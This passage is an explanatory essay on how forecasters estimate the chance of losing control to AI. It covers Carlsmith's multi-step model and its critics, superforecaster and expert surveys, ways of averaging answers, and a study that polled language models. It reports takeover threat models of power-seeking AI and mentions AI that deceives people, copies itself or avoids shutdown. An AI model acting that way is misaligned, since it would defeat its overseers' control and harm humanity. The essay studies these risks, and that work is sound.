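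A forecast of permanent loss of control would stop at the fifth step, which gives a probability of 5.4%. The 14% after the fourth step includes disasters that people manage to contain and that fall far short of disempowering everyone. The threshold for that step is $1 trillion in damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas.

The third and fifth steps reduce the total most. On the third, Carlsmith thinks developers might remove much of the danger by training strongly against any power-seeking they can observe, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment. On the fifth, he thinks governments might respond to a very damaging failure with new laws or even bans.

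Carlsmith calls the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to above 10% without giving new figures for the steps. The product doubles if each of the first five probabilities rises by only 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%.

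### Why each step has to assume the earlier ones

The method rests on a rule of probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The rule holds for any events and any number of steps, but a forecaster can still get a wrong answer by using the wrong numbers. The most common mistake is to use the chance of B as it looks today instead of the chance of B if A has happened.

Suppose AI alignment is equally likely to turn out hard or easy, and consider three steps: companies deploy misaligned systems, the systems do great damage, and people fail to stop them. If alignment is hard, each step has a 90% chance. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Seen from today, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is almost three times as high:

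0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

A forecaster who estimates each step assuming the earlier ones have happened gets the same result. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, alignment is probably hard, so the second step has an 82% chance, and if that happens too, the third has an 89% chance.

In a shorter version of the argument, Carlsmith leaves out the step about incentives and lowers the probability of the alignment step from 40% to 35%, because he thinks a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying if nobody has a strong incentive to build it. He gives strong incentives an 80% probability, so these figures imply only a 15% chance of the alignment step when incentives are weak, since 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%.

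### Whether many steps make the answer too low

Yudkowsky thinks people should not forecast this way. He calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

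The initial 2% may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The estimates for the later stages were more clearly mistaken. A candidate who has already passed four difficult stages is probably much stronger than he seemed at the start, and forecasters find it hard to change their minds that much about something they are only imagining. Arbital adds that people avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. Six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%, six at 80% to 26%, and six at 70% to 12%.

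Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applied this objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He observes that if people say about 50% whenever they feel unsure, multiplying six steps gives 1.6% and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method. Soares put the three steps of the shorter version at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly estimated all six steps, he got a lower answer, 69%, even though he was on guard against the effect.

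Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have many parts. To estimate the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, a forecaster should multiply several small probabilities. Forecasters therefore have to find the steps that a reasonable person could be unsure about separately. He thinks three is close to the minimum for AI catastrophe: powerful AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. His own three-step version gives 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%, about the same as his six-step version. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because he already knew the six-step answer and tried to be consistent with it.

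Most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from disagreement about the world. Soares doubts that an AI system able to do $1 trillion of damage would often stop short of killing everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did after COVID-19. Carlsmith points out that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, changed behaviour a great deal.

Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work an egregious example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replies that his estimate did assume the earlier steps at each stage, and that two bad examples do not discredit a whole method. Businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each stage, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the total. However, nobody can measure any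 of the probabilities in Carlsmith's estimate the way a business can measure its rates from thousands of visitors.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) gives some idea of the size of the effect. It reports a survey in which 42 people interested in AI risk estimated steps like Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds AGI. Their average answers multiply to 18.7%, while their direct estimates of the whole risk averaged 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The direct estimates are about a quarter to a third higher, which is far too little to explain the gap between Carlsmith and Soares. Some of the difference may come from the averaging. If the same people give high answers at every step, the average of their individual products is higher than the product of the average answers.

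### Several routes to the same outcome

Multiplying the steps gives the probability of one route, so the total probability is at least that high. Carlsmith's route leaves out cases such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. He would add one or two percentage points for these cases. Soares would add more, mainly for systems deployed unintentionally.

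A disjunctive model counts several routes that each lead to the outcome. If no two routes can happen together, the probability of the outcome is the sum of their probabilities. If the routes are independent, it is 1 minus the product of the chances of avoiding each one, the same calculation used to combine the risks of successive years.

A disjunctive model can overstate a risk, just as a long list of steps can understate it. If there are six independent routes to losing control, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 47%. Someone who wants a high number can keep adding routes, since 10% rarely sounds unreasonable for any one of them.

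The routes are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose all six require alignment to fail, which has a 20% chance, and each then has a 50% chance. Each route has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one occurs is just under 20%, because none can occur in the 80% of cases where alignment succeeds.

Even a single route can seem more likely than it is, because people tend to find detailed stories convincing. Carlsmith had this concern about his own argument, writing that it describes a very specific way things could go and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk tend to be worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers, but says this is difficult.

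Soares recommends also writing a list of steps for the opposite outcome. For illustration, he supposes that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and are competent. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith's three steps give a 4.6% chance of catastrophe. The two chances should add up to 100%, but they add up to 27%, so at least one list must leave out most of the ways to reach its outcome.

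Carlsmith answers that humanity does not need all three of Soares's conditions to survive. It might have only 15 years and still survive if alignment is easy. Carlsmith's own list is open to the same objection, since a catastrophe might not require every step on it. He replied that he did not expect the routes his list misses to account for more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. Even if they accounted for half, the total risk would be only about 10%.

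### What other people put on the same steps

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and estimate the steps themselves. It also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters do so. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) presents the superforecasters' answers. The table compares their medians with Carlsmith's figures and those of four reviewers. The last two columns give the product of the six steps' probabilities and the overall probability each person or group stated.

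| Forecaster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
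| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Separate estimates for each step show where people disagree, which a single overall estimate cannot do. The superforecasters' first four answers together give a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI, not far below Carlsmith's 14%. They differ mainly on whether such a disaster would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, to which Carlsmith gives a 40% chance and the superforecasters 5%. An argument between them about when advanced AI will arrive would therefore not address their main disagreement.

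The superforecasters also put only 40% on the sixth step, but this matters less for a forecast of loss of control. Carlsmith regards that step as largely a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to good forecasters. Multiplying the superforecasters' estimates for the first five steps gives 0.5%, about a tenth of his figure. He lowered his confidence only somewhat, partly because their written arguments didn't persuade him and partly because superforecasters have less of a track record on long-range questions.

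Kokotajlo's stated 65% is well above the product of his answers, and he was one of the reviewers who raised the multiple-stage fallacy. He evidently trusted his overall judgement more than the multiplication. The superforecasters' stated 1% is also higher, at five times the product of their answers, but possibly because each figure is a separate group median, and these medians need not be consistent with one another.

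The same problem affects an interactive model that the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built from Carlsmith's steps. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the reviewers' median as 9.15%, but the overall probabilities that twelve reviewers stated range from 0.00002% to over 77%, and their median is between 2% and 3.5%. The model probably multiplies the median estimates for each step, which gives about 10% for these reviewers. A reader could easily mistake 9.15% for a typical reviewer's estimate, when most of them gave a lower figure.

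To allow for the possibility that Carlsmith's list of steps is misguided, users of the model can also give some weight to other arguments, such as comparisons with earlier technologies. Someone who gives the 9.15% estimate from the steps three times as much weight as a 2% estimate from those other arguments would get (3 × 9.15% + 2%) / 4, or about 7.4%.

### Uncertain inputs and the choice of average

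A forecaster who says 40% for a step may be unsure whether the right figure is 10% or 80%. Bates argues that this uncertainty matters a great deal when people multiply the steps' probabilities, because one low probability is enough to make the product low.

Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a true probability of 20% or 90%, independently of the others. The average for each step is 55%. The overall risk is the product of the six probabilities, and it averages 2.8%. It is below that average in 89% of the 64 possible combinations, but it is 53% in the one where every step has a probability of 90%. The riskiest 11% of combinations account for about 70% of the average risk.

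Bates applied this idea to the survey answers, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord developed for estimating whether humanity is alone in the universe. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker whose own estimate of the risk, given AGI, was 15%. Bates found that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

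The 1.6% figure depends on the type of average. Bates converted each simulated probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds and converted the result back to a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same simulated forecasts is 9.65%. Critics objected that the arithmetic mean is the right average for a bet, which the Future Fund had asked about.

They are right, as a simpler case shows. Take two equally likely worlds, one with a 1% risk and the other with a 50% risk:

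- The arithmetic mean is (1% + 50%) / 2 = 25.5%.
- The geometric mean of the probabilities is √(0.01 × 0.50) = 7.1%.
- The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is 9.1%.

In 1,000 such cases, about 500 would be in the safer world and produce 5 disasters, and 500 would be in the more dangerous world and produce 250. That makes 255 disasters, or 25.5%. Someone who charged $7.10 for a bet that pays $100 in a disaster would lose an average of $18.40 per bet. In general, the probability of an event is the arithmetic mean of its probabilities in each possible world, weighted by the chance of being in that world.

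The geometric mean of probabilities is also inconsistent. The chances of avoiding disaster in the two worlds are 99% and 50%, and their geometric mean is 70%. Adding the 7.1% for disaster gives only about 77%, when the total should be 100%. Bates's use of odds avoids this inconsistency but still gives too low a figure for a bet.

Geometric means are easier to justify when the 1% and 50% are two people's estimates of the same risk, because pooling different people's answers is a separate problem from averaging over possible worlds. Bates's data are hard to classify because they began as people's opinions, which the analysis then treated as possible worlds. One critic suggested first pooling the opinions on each step with a geometric mean, then taking the arithmetic mean over the remaining uncertainty.

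Bates replied that the choice of average mattered less than the spread. Someone deciding what to research should care whether a 10% risk means 10% in every plausible world, or almost no risk in most and near-certain disaster in a few. In the second case, finding out early which world we are in is very valuable, and Bates recommended studying how likely alignment is to turn out easy. But the spread doesn't justify setting the overall probability of losing control below the arithmetic mean.

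### Dung's argument without numbers

The philosopher Leonard Dung uses similar steps to argue that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, defends four main premises:

1. By 2100, humanity is able to build AI that could permanently disempower it.
2. If humanity is able to build such AI, someone will.
3. If someone builds such AI, at least some of it will be misaligned.
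4. If some of it is misaligned, some misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.

A fifth premise, that the attempt succeeds by 2100, is almost true by definition, because Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. Dung's first premise therefore already covers people's ability to fight back, which Carlsmith considers in the fifth step. Readers who accept that premise just because AI is advancing quickly may not realise they are also accepting that people would fail to stop such an AI.

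Dung gives reasons for each premise but no probabilities, and invites readers to supply their own. Because the argument is valid, its conclusion is at least as likely as all the premises being true together. Suppose the fifth premise is certain. A reader who gives each of the other four a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets 66% for all five, and a reader who gives each 50% gets 6%. Dung concludes that disempowerment will happen, which requires premise probabilities near 90%, and the paper's arguments are too tentative to establish them. Dung admits, for example, that scaling up current methods might not lead to AGI and that AI systems might have messy motives that limit their pursuit of power.

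The "if" in these premises can also mislead, because in logic an if-then statement can count as true whenever its first part is false. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity will be able to build such AI, and a 40% chance that someone builds it in that case. On the logical reading, the second premise is 70% likely to be true, because it also counts as true in the half of futures where nobody can build the AI. Multiplying 50% by 70% gives 35%, but the chance that someone builds it is only 50% × 40%, or 20%, so failing to assume the earlier step makes the result too high here.

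Dung's third premise can also come true in several ways. Many companies and governments may eventually be able to build such AI, and the premise is true if just one of them gets alignment wrong. If 20 developers each have an independent 10% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 88%. If they all use the same alignment method, it could be close to 10%. Carlsmith's steps allow for the same effect, but a reader who pictures one typical developer while estimating the steps' probabilities would miss it.

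## Asking experts, forecasters and AI models for a number

Forecasters need a probability for loss of control as a whole or, if they break it into steps, for each step. These probabilities usually come from somebody's judgement. Elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting such judgements. Whoever runs it has to decide whom to ask, how to word the question, whether respondents may discuss it and how to combine their answers, and each decision can change the result a great deal.

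### Choosing the respondents

AI Impacts runs the most widely quoted survey of AI researchers. According to its *FAQ*, the group writes to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at one of six leading AI venues, rather than choosing the experts itself.

According to Portfolio, the researchers sent 19,874 invitations for the latest round, in December 2024, and got 2,052 responses (10%). They excluded responses from people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 to analyse. Respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023.

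The median doubled, but opinion probably moved much less. The mean rose by only about an eighth. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents in December 2024 gave at least 10%. If only 49% had, the median would have been below 10%, and quite possibly still 5%.

Respondents also disagreed widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents in the December 2024 round answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. Hanania takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything, which leaves outsiders with no consensus to defer to.

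Nine in ten of the people invited did not respond, and those who did may be unusually worried about AI. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague; in 2023, the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. That year, 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

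Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. They would then make up 51% of respondents but only 34% of the whole field, since (0.51 / 2) / (0.51 / 2 + 0.49) = 0.34. The median would fall, but about a third of AI researchers would still see a risk of at least 10%.

A factor of two is larger than the differences in response rate that AI Impacts found between demographic groups in 2023. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction. But these differences are only indirect evidence about how response rates vary with opinion, and AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably keener to take part.

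To check whether people already worried about AI drive the result, AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median in 2023 was also 5%, which mostly rules this out. But if people who have thought little about a subject give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may just be what people say when something seems unlikely but possible.

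According to Portfolio, a sample of published authors probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. These researchers might expect powerful AI sooner without expecting it to be more dangerous.

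People who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with superforecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants. Those two figures are probably swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI. Only about 30 AI experts answered them.

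The table gives each group's median for two outcomes that AI might cause. The tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
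| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The AI experts and superforecasters disagree much more, in relative terms, about the risk of extinction by 2030 than by 2100. The experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and eight times theirs for 2100.

Part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts comes from disagreement about when AGI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk assuming that AGI exists by 2070. The median for extinction by 2100 was 1% among the superforecasters who took part, compared with 0.225% in the tournament, and 6% among the AI experts, compared with 2%. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%. The experts' median was thus about nine times the superforecasters' in the tournament,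 six times in the survey for 2100, and little more than twice for 2200.

It isn't clear which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters have a good record, but mostly on political and economic questions over short periods. AI experts know the technology better, but Hadshar suggests they may be more prone to groupthink. The answers to some of the tournament's short-range questions are now known, but they provide only indirect evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2100.

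The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders shows how much the selection of respondents can affect a result. The median was 25%, and nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, asked them to read memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that many attendees had formed their views earlier and had probably answered before reading the memos. That is a fair reply about the memos, but the invitations matter more, because people who put the risk at 0.1% are unlikely to make a career of reducing it and so are unlikely to be invited.

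### Wording the question

AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. One has no time limit, one covers the next 100 years, and one is about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The table shows the 2023 results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
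| No time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The time limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points. That drop may be partly due to chance, because answers to the undated version had a standard deviation of 23 points. With that much spread, the means of two random groups of these sizes would typically differ by about one point even if the wording had no effect.

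The difference may be small because researchers expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, which would fit their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Or they may have had a general sense of the risk and paid little attention to the period. AI Impacts can't tell which explanation is right, because each person saw only one version of the question. It could find out by asking the same people about ten, 50 and 100 years.

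The version about control is the closest to a forecast of loss of control. People who answered it gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction caused by AI in general, even though extinction through inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI and so can't be more likely than all kinds together. The difference in means, 3.2 points, is almost three times what chance would typically produce. Naming the cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Carlsmith worried that his own argument could convince people more than it should because it tells a detailed story.

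In December 2024 the mean was 18.2% across all three versions and 18.3% for the undated version, so the other two must have averaged about 18%. These effects are small compared with those on estimated arrival dates, which a change of wording moved by more than half a century.

All three versions offer extinction as a possible result, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that this framing itself promotes the idea of an existential threat. An open question avoids this problem. Portfolio mentions a different survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to give their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk.

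Answers to the open question show that few researchers raise extinction unprompted, though a reader who saw only the 10% median might think otherwise. The two results are compatible, because a person can see a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more from day to day about something else. In the December 2024 survey, 83% of respondents considered the spread of false information through AI a substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

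The format of the answer can matter even more. In a survey of the public by the tournament's organisers, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was a few per cent when people wrote a percentage. It was below one in a million when they completed the phrase "1 in …" after seeing examples of rare events. People writing a percentage have few natural choices below 1% and may feel that 0% is too strong a claim. Reading about events with a chance of one in several million may lead people to choose a similar number. It is hard to say which answer is closer to what these people believe, or whether they had a belief that precise before anyone asked.

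AI Impacts also asked AI researchers for percentages. Researchers use numbers more than most people do, but some may still have said 5% when they meant something far smaller, a possibility that the AI Impacts FAQ discusses. This is less of a concern for tournament participants, who spent months on their forecasts, wrote out their reasons and were comfortable with figures such as 0.0001%.

The question also has to state the threshold for harm and the conditions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks over the next five years. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

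The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks. Only five risks stayed above 10% if they take pragmatic measures. Few surveys about extinction state such a condition, so some respondents may give lower estimates than others because they expect governments to act.

The panel's highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. This category includes systems that deceive people or copy themselves, and covers harm from misuse and accidents as well as from misaligned AI. The tournament's AI experts had given a median of 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. The two figures are not directly comparable, so the roughly 60-fold gap does not measure how much experts' concern changed over the three years between them. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe required at least around 800 million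 deaths, some 800 times the Delphi study's threshold, and the Delphi panel could also count a purely financial disaster. The Delphi figures are also means, whereas the tournament reported medians.

A reader also cannot combine the 24 risks as if they were independent, because the categories overlap. A bioweapon designed with AI's help, for example, could count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability. Treating the risks as independent would give a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, even if each had only a 5% chance. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what the experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, and warn that slightly different definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

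Careful wording of a question doesn't help readers if reports of the answers leave it out. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, first said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, out of three, as the best description of what had happened. An expert who was sure the share would be 23% would give the rapid scenario no chance of being the most popular choice, because one of the three must get at least a third. The organisers corrected the summary after a reader pointed out the error.

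### Letting respondents discuss it

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. After each round, they see other people's ratings and reasons and can change their own. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to famous experts, and the repeated rounds can clear up disagreements that come only from reading a definition differently. The answers may also converge because people dislike being far from the group, so agreement after three rounds doesn't prove that the experts learned something.

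The tournament used more open discussion. Participants worked in teams through four stages, and the organisers gave prizes for good written arguments as well as for accuracy. Some participants doubted, for example, that AI would have much reason to make the great effort needed to kill millions of people in remote places. Others answered that AI might use up resources that people need to survive, or that humans might die as bystanders while AI systems fought one another. When the discussion ended, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction was still eight times the superforecasters'.

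The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions scored best. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median forecast of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the best-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%. Both are far below the medians for the full groups.

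If people who predict opinions well also predict events well, the superforecasters' lower numbers deserve more weight. There is some evidence of such a link for short-range forecasts. But superforecasters predicted opinions better than experts did only because they were better at predicting what other superforecasters thought. The two groups were equally good at predicting what experts thought. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another at length, so they may already know what their colleagues think.

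The Forecasting Research Institute then held a longer discussion with fewer people. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, it brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI risk. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

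The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the project's arguments.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

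Expectations for the next few years did not explain much of the disagreement either. Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics put little trust in theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The concerned group would worry less if years went by without one.

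Even resolving one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. This is partly because the two groups were unsure about different things. The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment research, while those for the sceptics were mostly about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking, so a finding that would greatly change one group's forecasts might hardly affect the other's. Whether their own peers would change their minds was among the most informative questions for both groups, which suggests that people partly take their views on AI risk from those around them.

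The groups agreed more about the distant future. The concerned group's median probability of a very bad outcome from AI (extinction, a major fall in population, or very low well-being) over the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

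The sceptics' 0.12% therefore largely reflects a view that the danger will come slowly or fall short of extinction. Many of them considered their own forecasts worryingly high. The thousand-year question changed both the period and the outcomes, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the agreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found a more general difference in outlook. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. That reference class can produce the highest base rates for extinction. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

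People who discussed the results online disagreed about what this last difference means. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point to the past, so the concerned group relied on theory because of the position it was defending and not from a general taste for theory. Another accepted this explanation but argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. This commenter took the failure to persuade a group of proven forecasters as a strong sign that the argument was too weak. But superforecasters have no record on questions like this one, which makes the failure to persuade them weaker evidence.

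### Combining the answers

Respondents who still disagree after discussion leave the organisers with many numbers and usually a wish to publish one. The choice of average matters most when the answers are skewed, as they are here. Take nine invented respondents whose answers resemble those of December 2024:

0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40%, 70%

The median of the nine answers is 10% and the mean is 18.5%. The geometric mean of odds, which Bates used, is 6.3%. The mean is almost three times the geometric mean of odds, even though both are calculated from the same answers.

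The averages also react differently when one person becomes more extreme:

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine above | 10% | 18.5% | 6.3% |
| Lowest changes from 0.1% to one in a million | 10% | 18.5% | 3.0% |
| Highest changes from 70% to 99% | 10% | 21.7% | 9.2% |

Neither change affects the median. This makes it robust to joke answers and typing errors, but it also means the median doesn't reflect how worried the most and least worried people are. A single very small answer can halve the geometric mean of odds, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero. Some AI researchers answer 0%, so an analyst who wants this average has to drop those answers or replace them with a small positive number. The table shows how much the average can depend on that number.

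The mean suits someone who thinks one of the nine is right but has no idea which, because it averages over the possible worlds. The geometric mean of odds gives the same weight to a change from 0.1% to 1% as to a change from 10% to about 53%. That is sensible if respondents chose their small numbers carefully, but less so if they gave 0.1% and 1% almost interchangeably.

Comparisons between studies should at least use the same average. The December 2024 survey of AI researchers had a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%, and the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders had a mean of 34% and a median of 25%. Comparing the researchers' mean with the safety leaders' median would make the gap between the groups look small, while comparing the researchers' median with the safety leaders' mean would make it look large.

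An organiser can also publish the spread. For arrival dates, Adamczewski recommends saying that experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103, instead of giving a median year. For extinction or disempowerment, an organiser could report that the middle half of AI researchers give between 1% and 25%. This range is less quotable than 10%, but it shows that the 10% is not a consensus.

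### Asking AI models

AI models can answer the same questions at very little cost. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the undated AI Impacts question. Each model gave a probability, a 90% confidence interval, a main cause and a short explanation. Kauk repeated every query five times and averaged the results.

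The models' answers varied far less than those of the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models' median was more pessimistic than the researchers' (10.0% against 5%), but their mean was less pessimistic (10.2% against 16.2%).

Agreement among the 241 respondents is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be, because developers train language models on much of the same text, including earlier surveys and many quotations of figures such as 10%. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and more models may have drawn on such sources without citing them. Developers also adjust models to give measured answers on controversial subjects, which could push their estimates away from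 both 0% and 70%.

There is a simple way to see how little the number of models may count for. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, then n respondents are worth this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models count as only 241 / 121, or about two, independent opinions. Adding another thousand models would hardly change that. The true correlation is probably high, but nobody knows it because nobody knows the right answer. The same formula applies to people, so superforecasters who talk mostly to one another, or safety leaders who have read the same memos, also count as fewer independent opinions than there are people in the group.

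Some of Kauk's results don't look like simple repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical answer rose from 7.0% for a model costing $0.03 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) to 13.2% for one costing $16. Models that reasoned for longer kept about the same estimate but raised the top of their range. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did.

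Newer models may agree more because they share more training data, and expensive ones may just have learned the published estimates more thoroughly, so this is not necessarily a sign that better models understand the danger better. According to Kauk, the data do not show that models are becoming able to assess their own capabilities. Kauk suggests testing the influence of published estimates by withholding them from a model's training and seeing whether its answer changes.

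The models had to choose one main cause from a list of four. They chose rogue AI, meaning a loss of control over AI, in 88% of answers and competitive pressures in 10%. Kauk's definition of competitive pressures includes people ceding control to AI systems, so a gradual handover could count there instead of under rogue AI. The 88% is therefore closer to a measure of the active form of loss of control than of both forms.

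A single answer from a single model, such as a chatbot's p(doom) posted online, is even weaker evidence. When Kauk asked the same model again with the same settings, it often gave a different probability, and all the runs named the same cause in only 72% of cases.

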